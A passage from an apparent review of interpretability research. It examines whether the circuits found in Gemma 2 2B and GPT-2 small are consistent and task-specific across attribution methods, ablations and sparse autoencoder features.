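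Part of the consistency comes from counting each hidden layer as a single part. Only 26 of Gemma 2 2B's 234 parts are hidden layers, and its addition circuit under EAP-IG consists of about 24 of these layers. The circuits for the other tasks also contain most of the hidden layers, so they can hardly differ much. This is also a problem for the random control, because the model doesn't have 24 other hidden layers to sample.

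Unfortunately, the choice of method can change a circuit more than the choice of task does. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task, when made of heads and hidden layers, had an overlap of 0.23 on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

Addition is a partial exception to the lack of specificity. Li and Subramani compared pairs of tasks and removed only the heads and hidden layers that belonged to one task's circuit and not the other's, using parts that appeared for every example. For addition, this eliminated 95% of the accuracy on sums and 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks. For the other tasks, the procedure did about as much harm to other tasks as to the task itself, or more. A similar doubt about specificity remained for the copying heads Huang identified in GPT-2 small.

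Li and Subramani also tried sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B. Feature circuits were about a tenth the size of neuron circuits and equally specific, but only slightly more consistent on most tasks. Removing the 256 features shared by most IOI sentences left accuracy at 100%. Removing each sentence's own most important features lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, which divides its probability by at least 160,000. Li and Subramani infer that the shared features represent the sentence template and that the features that select the name vary between sentences. The individual sets were probably 4 to 12 times as large as the shared one, so their size may explain some of the extra damage.
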